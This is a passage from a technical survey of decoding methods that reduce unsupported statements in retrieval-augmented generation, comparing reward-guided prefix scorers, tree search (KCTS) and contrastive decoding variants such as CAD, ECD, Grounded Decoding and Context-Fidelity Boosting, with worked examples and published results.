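p(y) × exp(w × r(y))

which is the usual token rule applied to whole answers. This distribution gives the highest average reward for a given amount of departure from the base model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on a reward, aims at the same one.

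To find how often the ideal decoder would choose a token v next, add up this formula over every finished answer that begins with the current prefix and then v. The base model's probability for each of these answers is the probability of v times the probability of the continuation c that follows it. (The probability of the prefix is the same for all candidates and cancels.) The total is

p(v) × Σ p(c | v) · exp(w × r), summed over all continuations c

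The sum is an average over the continuations that the base model would write by itself, so the ideal weight of a token is

p(v) × E[exp(w × r)]

where E stands for that average. Dividing each token's weight by the total for all tokens gives its new probability.

In the example, suppose a supported answer has a reward of 1, an unsupported answer has a reward of 0, and the reward weight is 2. A supported answer then counts exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and an unsupported one exp(0) = 1.

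| | "was" | "makes" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of completions that are supported | 20% | 90% |
| Average of exp(2 × reward) | 2.28 | 6.75 |
| Ideal weight | 1.37 | 2.70 |
| New probability | 34% | 66% |

If the decoder applies the same rule to the rest of the sentence, 87% of its answers are supported, compared with 48% without the reward.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for real text because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Ten plausible tokens at each of 20 remaining positions give 10²⁰ continuations. Sampling takes less computation, but still a lot. Drawing 20 continuations for each of 10 candidates at every position of a 100-token answer means generating about a million tokens. The estimates would also be rough, since 20 samples from a branch with a true support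 rate of 50% can easily give anything from 30% to 70%.

Most practical methods therefore train a *prefix scorer*, a model that reads an unfinished text and predicts the eventual reward, such as Yang and Klein's classifier in FUDGE. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) generalize the idea in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They have the base model write many answers, score each finished answer, and use that score as the training target for every prefix. A single answer's score is a noisy target, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average score over all answers that share the prefix. Four in five answers beginning "The firm was" would have a reward of 0 and the fifth a reward of 1, so the scorer would learn to return 0.2.

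In another version, the target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This version can learn from texts the base model did not write.

At each step, Mudgal and colleagues multiply a token's probability by exp(w × average reward). This only approximates the ideal weight, because it averages the rewards before taking the exponential. In the example, it gives "makes" a probability of 73%, while the ideal is 66%. They prove that their rule is the best solution to a narrower problem, in which the decoder adjusts one token and the base model then writes the rest unguided.

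### Reward models that have seen only finished texts

ARGS has no prefix scorer and relies on a reward model trained only on complete answers. To prove that such a model can give arbitrary scores to prefixes, Rashid and colleagues write the reward for a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens:

r(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Comparisons between finished texts determine only the total reward, which can be divided among tokens in infinitely many ways. For example, the last token can receive the whole reward and every other token zero. A reward model that does this ranks finished answers perfectly, but it scores "The firm was" and "The firm makes" both zero, so the decoder writes what the base model would have written until the last token.

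The theorem shows that this can happen, but a trained network might still generalise sensibly to prefixes. A small check by Rashid and colleagues suggests that their reward model did not. Two people picked the more promising summary from each of several pairs, some complete and some cut off partway. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs cut at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length. These figures are very approximate, because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

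In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on dialogues in which people had preferred one reply to another. They cut both replies to the same length and recorded how often a reward model scored the opening of the preferred reply higher. It did so in 57% of pairs after five tokens and 60% after 50. They conclude that such models don't score partial and complete texts consistently.

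Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because five tokens contain little evidence of how a reply will end. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 choose between the openings, as stand-ins for human readers. At five tokens, these judges' choices matched the order of the finished replies in under 45% of pairs, even less often than the reward models' choices did. The reward models agreed with the judges more than 65% of the time at every length, so they seem to have judged the text written so far reasonably well, even though they could not reliably predict the order of the finished replies.

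### Training a scorer on prefixes

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues propose training directly on prefixes. They cut both texts in a preference pair to the same length and assume that the better text has the better opening. With enough data, the scores are no longer arbitrary, because the difference between two prefix scores reflects how likely one prefix is to lead to a preferred text and the other to a rejected one.

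They still don't give the ideal weights. Rashid and colleagues proved that the resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio:

(probability of the prefix with token i, under a policy optimised for texts of length i) / (probability of the prefix without it, under a policy optimised for texts of length i − 1)

A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to texts. Ideally, a single policy optimised for finished answers would supply both the numerator and the denominator. Here each position has its own policy, and no single RLHF policy corresponds to the whole sequence of choices. This is the trade-off for avoiding the exponential sums.

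In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, a separate reward model scored the summaries at an average of 2.36 with the new scorer, 1.57 with ARGS and −0.11 without guidance. On dialogues, the new scorer averaged −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference too small to distinguish from chance given standard errors near 0.19.

Xie and colleagues worried that this kind of training would teach a scorer to penalise good openings because the rest of the text turned out badly. Their method, SP-PRM, uses an existing reward model to rank each pair of prefixes. It discards pairs that the model ranks differently from the finished texts, and gives more weight to pairs ranked with high confidence. They report improvements of 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4's evaluation scores across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning. The benefit for token-level guidance was modest. With ARGS on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters,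 the share of dialogue replies that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unguided ones rose from 56.3% to 57.0%.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to any averaging over the base model's continuations. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a scorer trained by Mudgal and colleagues' method scores the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer. FaRMA, the scorer Rashid and colleagues propose, gives a prefix the reward of its best possible completion. They train it to match each prefix's score to the highest score available one token later.

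The ideal weight falls between these two positions, and the reward weight w determines where. At w = 0.1, the average of exp(w × r) is 1.19 for the risky prefix and 1.49 for the safe one. At w = 1, the averages are about 202 and 55. Raising the reward weight therefore shifts the preference from the prefix with the better average to the one with the better maximum, because a more heavily guided decoder is more likely to avoid the bad branch when it gets there.

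The best-completion score for support doesn't show which prefixes are likely to lead to errors, because almost any prefix without an error can still become a fully supported answer. "The firm was" can continue with "founded in 1987", so it gets the same top score as "The firm makes", even though the base model makes an error four times out of five after "was". The decoder can therefore catch the error only when it appears.

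FaRMA is also faster than conventional scorers because it processes the prefix once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, rather than processing the prefix again for each candidate token. On the Reddit summaries, this reduced the average time per text from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.15 to 1.56 for three methods that score candidates one at a time.

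A prefix scorer can also fail if it was trained only on the base model's answers, because those contain few examples of the prefixes that a guided decoder produces. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) addresses this by repeating the training. The method samples four answers to each prompt from the base model, trains a scorer on them, uses it to guide the next set of answers, and trains again on those.

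On dialogues, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third added only 0.05. On summaries, the second round had almost no effect (4.25 to 4.3). GPT-4 rated the guided dialogue replies above unguided ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for replies guided by a scorer trained with FUDGE's method.

These experiments measured general quality, as people or reward models judge it. None of them tested whether an answer stayed within a source.

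### Labelling the first unsupported token

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) combined a prefix scorer with a search in *KCTS* (knowledge-constrained tree search), and tested both on text that had to stay faithful to a given passage. Their base model was Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The scorer was the same model with a trained add-on equal to 0.21% of its weights.

They first had to decide how to label the prefixes of an unsupported text. One example of such a text is "The firm, which Ruth Tarnbrook founded, makes pressure gauges." FUDGE cuts a text at a random point and gives the prefix the label of the whole text, so "The firm, which" counts as a bad prefix although nothing in it is wrong. NADO, a method from 2022, has the same problem because it gives every token in the text the same label.

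Choi and colleagues label each token 1 until the first hallucinated token, and 0 from there to the end. If an answer begins "The firm, which" and then names an invented founder, Ruth, the opening words are labeled 1, while "Ruth" and everything after it are labeled 0, including the accurate words about pressure gauges. One reason for labeling this way is snowballing, where an early error makes later ones more likely. The labels also suit decoding, because once the answer contains the invented founder, no continuation can make it fully supported.

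They describe these labels as estimates of how well supported the finished text will be. That is accurate for the 0 labels, but the 1 labels are optimistic, because a prefix gets a 1 if it contains no error yet, even if the text goes wrong at the next token. The scorer therefore learns to detect errors already in the prefix, and like FaRMA it would rate "The firm was" and "The firm makes" equally.

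Labelling real errors token by token would have required a lot of human work, so Choi and colleagues made synthetic ones in two ways:

- They paired a reply with a randomly chosen passage in place of its own. The reply still fits the conversation but no longer follows from the passage, so every token gets a 0.
- After a similar swap of passages, they cut the reply at a random point and had Flan-T5-XL finish it at a temperature of 1.4, which makes unlikely words more common. Only the new tokens get a 0.

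The dialogue training set had 20,000 original replies, 10,000 replies with a swapped passage, and 8,832 replies with a new ending. The summary training set had about 13,000 original examples and about 13,000 altered ones, all with new endings.

The labels are noisy, because a randomly generated ending may happen to be accurate. UniEval, a separate model that rates text by answering yes-or-no questions about it, gave the original dialogue replies an average groundedness of 0.95 and the altered ones 0.63, so many of the altered replies were probably still at least partly supported. The drop for summaries was larger, from 0.88 to 0.36. However, 78% of the high-temperature tokens in the dialogues were among the base model's 50 most likely, so the scorer learned mostly from errors that the base model could plausibly make.

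### Searching ahead for supported text

KCTS uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. The text so far is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible next token. The search explores promising branches in rounds of four steps before the decoder selects a token.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree, always taking the token with the highest priority, until it reaches a point that it has not yet extended.
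2. *Expansion.* The base model supplies its 50 most likely next tokens, which become new branches.
3. *Evaluation.* The scorer rates the text up to the selected point. Traditional versions first write the text out to the end, which takes much longer.
4. *Backpropagation.* The search adds this rating to the running average of every token on the path back to the root.

The priority of a token in the selection step is

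average rating + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where p is the base model's probability for the token, n is the number of times the search has taken it, N is the number of visits to the point before it, and c is a constant that Choi and colleagues set to 3. The second term makes the search try tokens that the base model likes but the search has neglected.

Suppose the search has passed through "The firm" 16 times. It continued with "was" ten times, for an average rating of 0.3, and with "makes" six times, for an average of 0.9. The priorities are 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.95 for "was" and 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 × 4 / 7 = 1.59 for "makes", so the next round explores "makes". After 50 rounds, the decoder writes the token with the most visits and starts a new search from there.

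The search can make up for the scorer's inability to predict how a sentence will continue. The scorer first rates "The firm was" highly because it contains no error. Once the tree has grown to "The firm was founded by Ruth", where "Ruth" is the error, the scorer returns a low rating, which lowers the average for "was". This works only if the tree reaches the error. With 50 rounds and 50 branches at every point, the tree can extend only a short way in most directions.

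### Results on dialogue and summaries

The main test used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which each reply should draw on a particular Wikipedia passage. The table gives UniEval's ratings out of 100 for groundedness in the passage and for naturalness.

| Method | Prefix labels | Tree search | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, unguided | – | – | 75.7 | 71.7 |
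| FUDGE | Random cuts | No | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| Earlier tree search | Random cuts | Yes | 83.9 | 74.5 |
| KCTS scorer alone | First error | No | 87.9 | 70.3 |
| KCTS | First error | Yes | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023), unguided | – | – | 96.2 | 57.6 |

Search added 0.4 points with the older labels and 3.9 with the new ones. Looking ahead apparently helps only if the scorer can detect an error when the search reaches it. Without search, the new labels added 4.3 points over FUDGE.

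Human readers did not notice the fall in naturalness from 71.7 to 62.3. Three people rated the fluency of 100 replies from each system on a three-point scale, giving KCTS an average of 2.92 and the unguided model 2.64. They gave ChatGPT a perfect 3.00, although it has the lowest naturalness score in the table, so UniEval seems to give lower scores for something that readers don't mind.

Human raters scored groundedness at 1.95 for the unguided model, 2.19 for FUDGE, 2.37 for KCTS and 2.62 for unguided ChatGPT. They agreed with each other most on this question. KCTS closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the small unguided model and the much stronger ChatGPT, but a user with access to ChatGPT would have gotten more grounded answers by using it without guidance.

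Copying explains only part of the improvement. The raters marked 17% of KCTS's replies as unnatural copies of the passage, compared with 12% for the unguided model and 21% for FUDGE. Among the replies they did not mark as copies, groundedness still rose from 1.81 to 2.24.

Another part of the gain in groundedness scores may come from replies that use the passage where the unguided model ignored it. In one conversation, a user asks whether a crossbreed developed as a guide dog for people with allergies has been a success, and the passage explains that the dogs' coats do not shed. The unguided model answered "That's true!", which ignores the passage but does not invent a fact. With KCTS, the model gave the information about the coats. The published scores do not separate this kind of change from a reduction in unsupported facts.

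KCTS also failed when the passage did not answer the question. A user asked about the smell and taste of fish protein powder, and the passage covered only the powder's processing and its suitability as food. KCTS replied that the powder was a good source of protein and tasted good, neither of which is in the passage. None of the other systems said that the information was missing either.

The second test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On 50 summaries, the same raters scored groundedness at 2.60 for the unguided model, 2.90 for FUDGE, 2.97 for KCTS and 2.93 for ChatGPT. KCTS also raised completeness from 2.13 to 2.40, so its gain in groundedness did not come from saying less. ChatGPT's summaries were much more complete, at 2.88. The raters agreed with each other less than they had on the dialogues.

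Tree search did little to improve these summaries. Their UniEval score for consistency with the article was 86.0 without guidance, 96.6 with the KCTS scorer alone and 96.0 with the search added. The corresponding scores on MFMA, another automatic measure of factual consistency, were 64.6, 85.1 and 85.4. For this task, the better labels produced nearly all of the gain with a small fraction of the computation.

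### Guiding only the first tokens

Choi and colleagues also tried guiding only the beginning of each dialogue reply and letting the base model finish it without guidance. Full guidance covered up to 32 tokens.

| Tokens guided | 0 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 75.7 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

Guiding the first five tokens gave almost two-thirds of the full improvement. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the wording of an answer tends to change several tokens before the fact itself. A good opening can lead the model into a sentence that it can complete with information from the passage. The replies were short, though, and guiding five tokens is unlikely to keep a page-long answer within its sources.

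General reward models may be least useful at the start of a reply, where they would have the least influence over the wording. Xie and colleagues found that the difference between the scores of a better and a worse reply starts small and grows as the replies get longer. A 13-billion-parameter model reached 63% of its largest difference after 15 tokens, while a smaller model took 35 tokens to reach about the same percentage.

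### Limits of the KCTS experiments

Choi and colleagues supplied the correct passage for every reply in their experiments. A real RAG system retrieves several passages, some of them irrelevant, and the scorer would have to identify the relevant one. They name this as a limitation and suggest testing with retrieved text.

Two of the three human raters co-wrote the paper, and the third was a postgraduate at the same institution. The base model was also small and weak at the task to begin with. Fine-tuning the same Flan-T5-XL on the dialogue data gave it a groundedness score of 95.2 and a naturalness score of 76.4, both higher than KCTS achieved.

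Choi and colleagues tried once to guide a stronger model, GPT-3.5, using the scorer without the search. OpenAI's API returned at most the five most likely tokens, so they used the older GPT-2 XL to propose more candidates and sent the scorer's adjustments to GPT-3.5 with each request. Groundedness on 100 dialogues rose from 94.2 to 95.2. GPT-3.5 had little room to improve, and each token required a separate request that reprocessed the whole prompt.

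### The cost of guiding every token

Every run of a model over some text is a *forward pass*. Ordinary decoding needs one per token, and guidance adds more.

| Method | Base-model passes per token | Scorer passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 0 |
| FaRMA | 1 | 1 |
| Prefix-trained scorer, 10 candidates | 1 | 10 |
| FUDGE, 50 candidates | 1 | 50 |
| KCTS, 50 rounds of search | 50 | 50 |

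KCTS therefore needs 1,600 passes of the base model and 1,600 of the scorer to generate a 32-token reply, while ordinary decoding needs 32 passes in total. Using fewer search rounds would make KCTS faster, but Choi and colleagues expect it would also make the replies less grounded.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, because scorers differ in size. Rashid and colleagues estimated that ten calls to their reward model added 4.3 times the base model's computation when the base model was GPT-2 Large, but 0.47 times when it was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A small scorer saves less computation in tree search, which also runs the base model many times.

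For comparison, *Grounded Decoding* (2026) calculates two sets of next-token probabilities at each step instead of calling a scorer, and takes roughly twice as long per token as standard RAG. Calling the scorer less often also saves time. Mudgal and colleagues have the base model write several short blocks of tokens, then keep the block with the highest prefix score. Liu and colleagues found that scoring blocks balanced speed and quality better than scoring single tokens.

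### Searches since KCTS

Later work has mostly searched over fewer tokens or over larger units. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) scores the partial answer as the model writes and searches only where it finds suspect tokens. It samples replacements for them, keeps the few best-scoring paths, extends those paths and prunes again. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search one sentence at a time. It aims to make better use of the model's stored knowledge, so it does not test whether answers follow from retrieved text.

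Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, tested tree search with passages that a system had actually retrieved. Their search works on candidate answers, not tokens. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either writes an answer or retrieves more text, and the search runs for 24 rounds with at most three levels. An entailment classifier compares every sentence of an answer with each piece of evidence, and the sentence's reward is the highest value of

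P(entailment) − 0.2 × P(neutral) − 2 × P(contradiction)

over all the pieces. The reward for the answer is the average over its sentences. Scoring finished answers avoids the problem of judging prefixes, because the classifier always reads complete statements.

Averaged over the experiment's six question sets, adding the search to standard RAG raised the share of claims entailed by their cited evidence from 0.52 to 0.82 and lowered the contradiction rate from 0.15 to 0.06. These measurements probably overstate the gain in support, because the classifier that produced them also supplied the reward. Exact agreement with the reference answers, which does not depend on the classifier, rose from 25.8% to 31.2%, though some of that increase could come from the additional retrieval.

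The reward has two further weaknesses for this purpose. The penalty for an invented addition is only 0.2, a tenth of the penalty for a contradiction. The classifier also processes only one piece of evidence at a time, although four of the six question sets require evidence from more than one document.

Xu and colleagues add that repeated generation and checking make their system too slow for uses that need an immediate response. They also warn that the classifier may miss subtle contradictions in legal and medical text unless it is trained on such text.

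## Comparing predictions with and without the retrieved text

The base model can also supply a reward without an entailment classifier or a trained prefix scorer. It predicts the next token once with the retrieved text in its input and once without, and the difference between the two predictions shows which tokens the text has made more likely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as *context-aware decoding* (CAD).

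### Context-aware decoding

At each step, the model reads the retrieved text, the question and the answer so far, and computes one set of logits. It then reads the same question and answer without the retrieved text and computes a second set. CAD combines the two:

new logit = (1 + w) × logit with text − w × logit without text

At w = 0 this is ordinary decoding. The same formula can be written as

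new logit = logit with text + w × (logit with text − logit without text)

At a temperature of 1, a token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability by an amount that is the same for every token, so that amount cancels in the softmax. CAD is therefore the usual token rule with reward weight w and

reward = log p(token with text) − log p(token without text)

The reward is positive if the text made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely.

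Suppose the model has written "The firm dates from" and is choosing between "1987", which the Tarnbrook passage supports, and "1985", which it does not.

| | "1987" | "1985" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the passage | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability without the passage | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 1.39 | −0.18 |
| Share of the two tokens' combined probability, ordinary decoding | 44% | 56% |
| Share with CAD at weight 1 | 79% | 21% |

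At weight 1, CAD multiplies each probability in the first row by the ratio of that probability to the one in the second row. This gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for "1987" and 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.42 for "1985", so "1987" gets 79% of the total.

CAD works here because the passage had already removed most of the wrong year's lead. At weight 1, the supported token overtakes the wrong token only if the passage has cut the wrong token's lead in logits by more than half. In the persistent errors that Chen and colleagues measured, the wrong token typically led by 5.4 with the evidence in the input, so CAD at this weight would correct such an error only if the lead without the evidence were above 10.8. If the evidence has no effect on the model's logits, CAD changes nothing.

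The method avoids some difficulties of an outside scorer. It gives a reward to every token in the vocabulary, so a supported token can't be left off the shortlist, and both predictions use the same tokens. The main drawback is the second run, which nearly doubled the time per token in the speed tests of *Grounded Decoding*.

Bayes' rule gives another way to read the reward. If the two predictions behave like probabilities from one consistent model, the reward equals

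log p(text | question, answer with the new token) − log p(text | question, answer so far)

The second term is the same for every candidate, so CAD is a version of Yang and Klein's rule in which the attribute is the identity of the retrieved text. It favours tokens that would help a reader guess which passage the model was given. "1987" is a better clue to the Tarnbrook passage than "1985", and the passage also supports it. But being a good clue to a passage is neither necessary nor sufficient for being supported by it.

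Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using a weight of 0.5 for news summaries and 1 for questions. With LLaMA-30B, CAD raised the summaries' score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. The largest relative gain came on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions in which researchers replaced the answer in each passage with another name. The model answered with the substituted name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD.

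Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and they ignored the passage far more often than models that had. FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, which had this training, scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without CAD, and CAD added only 4.1 points. On the original Natural Questions, where the passages are unaltered, CAD lowered its score from 85.5% to 82.5%.

### Facts on which both sources agree

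CAD can penalise a supported fact because the model already knew it. Suppose the passage correctly states that the year is 1987. The model gives "1987" a probability of 0.95 without the passage and 0.90 with it, while "1978" goes from 0.01 to 0.05. The rewards are −0.05 for "1987" and 1.61 for "1978". With a reward weight of 1, the correct year's share of their combined probability falls from 95% to 77%.

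*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters in six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points on *counterfactual* passages, which contradicted what the models had learned, and lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. In one case, it changed a correct answer of "111" to "two". The losses on supported answers were larger when the model gave the answer a high probability without the passage, as the formula predicts.

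Based on these figures, CAD helps overall only if more than about 21% of passages contradict the model's stored knowledge. Augenstein's group found that sharp conflicts are rare in realistic data, so a fixed contrast could easily do more harm than good in everyday use.

One response is to vary the weight. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes AdaCAD, which sets the weight at each step from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the retrieved text, so the weight is close to zero when they agree. Varying the weight this way removes the loss on ordinary passages but also more than half of the gain on counterfactual ones.

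Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that CAD's comparison mixes two effects. Removing the passage also changes the instruction, since a prompt without a passage can't include "answer using the passage". When they changed the two parts separately, swapping in an unrelated passage lowered the log-probability of the models' chosen tokens about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. The instruction's smaller effect was more concentrated on passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge, so strengthening it does less harm on other passages. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, makes both comparisons, with a weight of 1 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage.

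*Accept or Repair* instead tries to replace the model's normal answer only if it fails a check. The program keeps the answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two contrastive methods, starting with CAD, and returns the first replacement that passes. It also rejects an answer that the model gives from stored knowledge when the passage favours a different one.

The two papers used the same models, questions and baseline runs, so their results are directly comparable. The scores combine overlap with the reference answer and accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

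| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

Accept-or-Repair turned only four of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages into errors. CAD turned 12.2% of them into errors according to *Accept or Repair*, and 7.1% according to *Two Views, Two Strengths*. Both papers report identical average scores for CAD, so they presumably define these errors differently. Checking whether the answer's words appear in the passage works well for a name or a number, but it would reject a supported paraphrase in a longer answer.

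### Irrelevant passages

CAD amplifies whatever effect the retrieved text has, even when the text is about something else. Suppose a user asks when Tarnbrook Instruments was founded, and the search returns only a passage saying that Calder Valves dates from 1985, which doesn't support any founding year for Tarnbrook. Without the passage, the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.50 and "1985" 0.02. With the passage, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding would choose "1985" over "1987" 40% of the time, and CAD at weight 1 would do so 92% of the time.

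Evidence-guided contrastive decoding (ECD), which Sui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ECD*, presented at the AAAI conference, is meant for searches that sometimes return poor passages. It blends the two predictions:

new logit = logit without text + v × (logit with text − logit without text)

where

v = uncertainty without text / (uncertainty without text + uncertainty with text)

If the passage makes the model more certain, v moves towards 1 and the passage counts for more.

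Earlier methods judged certainty from probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Sui and colleagues point out that logits of 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 82, 80 and 77. They treat larger logits as stronger evidence, so their measure of uncertainty multiplies two quantities, one for how evenly the 25 largest logits are spread and one that shrinks as the total of those logits grows. If the first set came from the run without the passage and the second from the run with it, the run with the passage would get about 90% of the weight. Treating larger logits as stronger evidence is open to question, because ordinary training also depends only on probabilities and doesn't directly fix the absolute size of the logits.

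Since v lies between 0 and 1, ECD never gives the passage more influence than ordinary RAG does. ECD is equivalent to CAD with a negative weight of v − 1. In the first example, where the Tarnbrook passage was relevant, setting v to 0.5 would lower the share of "1987" from 44% to 27%.

Sui and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first with passages known to be relevant and then with the tenth-ranked search result as a substitute for an irrelevant passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

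| Method | TriviaQA, relevant | Natural Questions, relevant | TriviaQA, tenth-ranked | Natural Questions, tenth-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 61.6 | 36.5 | 61.6 | 36.5 |
| Ordinary RAG | 84.3 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 22.4 |
| CAD, weight 1 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 25.7 | 24.5 |
| ECD | 85.4 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 45.2 |

With relevant passages, CAD did worse than ordinary RAG. With tenth-ranked passages, it scored 12 points lower on TriviaQA but 2 points higher on Natural Questions, so amplifying a poor passage does not always lower accuracy. ECD did much better with those passages, but its TriviaQA score is almost the same as the model's score with no passage at all, which suggests that it mostly recovered answers from the model's stored knowledge. Such answers may be right, but an irrelevant passage does not support them. ECD therefore suits a system that should answer correctly from any source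 better than one that must stay within its documents.

### Keeping the documents and dropping the question

*Grounded Decoding* changes what the second run contains. That run includes the retrieved documents and the answer so far but leaves out the question. The method then takes a weighted geometric mean of the two predictions:

log p(new) = (1 − η) × log p(documents and question) + η × log p(documents only) + constant

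The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written as a reward, each token gets its log probability given only the documents minus its log probability given both the documents and the question, weighted by η. CAD lowers the scores of tokens that are likely without the documents, whereas this method raises the scores of tokens that are likely from the documents alone. A geometric mean also keeps a token's score low if either prediction gives it almost no probability.

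The weight rises when the two predictions differ and when the search component rates its passages as relevant. In one biography, the weight was 0.06 at "The", 0.66 at "1947" and 0.64 at "Trieste", so the method acted mostly on the words that state facts.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared all methods on the same retrieved passages, tuning each one's settings on separate data.

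| Method | FActScore of biographies | Support rate on Natural Questions | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 71.2 | 62.1 | 47.5 |
| CAD | 74.5 | 65.4 | 49.8 |
| Grounded Decoding, fixed weight | 81.2 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Grounded Decoding, varying weight | 84.5 | 74.8 | 58.6 |

The biographies contained 23.4 facts on average with the full method and 24.5 with standard RAG, so stating fewer facts explains little of the gain. Exactly how the predictions are combined matters less than having the documents-only run. A simple weighted average of the two sets of probabilities reached a FActScore of 82.5.

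Without the question, the second run's prediction can be ambiguous when the documents cover several people or things, as the paper acknowledges. For example, if the documents cover both Tarnbrook Instruments and Calder Valves, and the answer so far is "The firm dates from", nothing in the second run shows which firm the user asked about. The model may then give "1985" as high a probability as "1987".

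ECD and Grounded Decoding both have results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, with versions of the same search model. ECD raised exact matches from 45.2% to 48.9%, and Grounded Decoding raised them from 41.2% to 47.6%. The larger gain for Grounded Decoding doesn't establish that it is the better method, because the different starting points show that the two set-ups were not equivalent. CAD lowered accuracy by 2 points in the ECD experiment, which fixed CAD's weight at 1, and raised it by 1 point in the Grounded Decoding experiment, which tuned the weight.

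### A bonus for words in the source

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler reward. They adapted it from watermarking, in which a program slightly favours certain tokens so that a detector can later recognise machine-written text. Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB) favours tokens that appear in the source. It comes in three versions:

- The static version adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source.
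- The context-aware version scales the bonus by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the source. The published algorithm computes this once, before the answer begins.
- The token-aware version divides the bonus unequally. A token gets more if the model is currently paying attention to it in the source and if its vector resembles those of the other source tokens.

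The static version needs no second run, but it rewards numbers and content words simply for appearing in the passage. Every number and content word in the false sentence "The firm has 1987 employees" comes from the Tarnbrook passage, so "1987" gets the same bonus as the correct "400". The accurate word "staff" gets no bonus because the passage says "employees". The bonus also leaves the logit of a memorized wrong answer unchanged, so the correct answer can overtake it only if the gap between their logits is smaller than the bonus.

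With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the context-aware version of CFB scored 66.9 on FactKB for XSum summaries, against 45.8 for CAD. On NQ-Synth, whose passages agree with the model's stored knowledge, the token-aware version answered 73.4% of questions correctly and CAD 66.8%. On NQ-Swap, the token-aware version answered only 32.4% correctly, against 58.5% for CAD and 86.5% for AdaCAD. These results fit the design, since CFB encourages the source's wording but does not suppress competing knowledge. The main comparisons do not include ordinary decoding, so they cannot show whether CFB improved on it.

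The token-aware version is also fragile. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the bonus based on vector similarity, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, fell from 35.8 to 4.5. Without that part, a few high-attention tokens may receive nearly all of the bonus, which would badly distort the text.

### Adding a trained evidence model

*Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes GuarantRAG, which compares complete answers before it writes the final one. GuarantRAG has two trained components. One decides whether a question needs retrieval, and the other, the *evidence model*, is a copy of the base model trained further to follow documents. The unchanged base model writes the final answer.

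If the question needs retrieval, the base model first answers it from stored knowledge. The evidence model then writes a second answer from the documents. It is trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely and rejected texts less likely. The retrieved text is the preferred example, and the base model's answer is the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected answer is sometimes correct, so this training can also penalise facts that appear in both texts. Additional training terms limit the second answer's length and keep it relevant to the question.

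Another language model splits the second answer into short factual segments. While the base model writes the final answer, the program finds the segment most similar to the current sentence and adds its vector e, multiplied by a weight γ, to the model's last internal vector h. With W as the model's final matrix, the result is

new logits = W × h + γ × W × e

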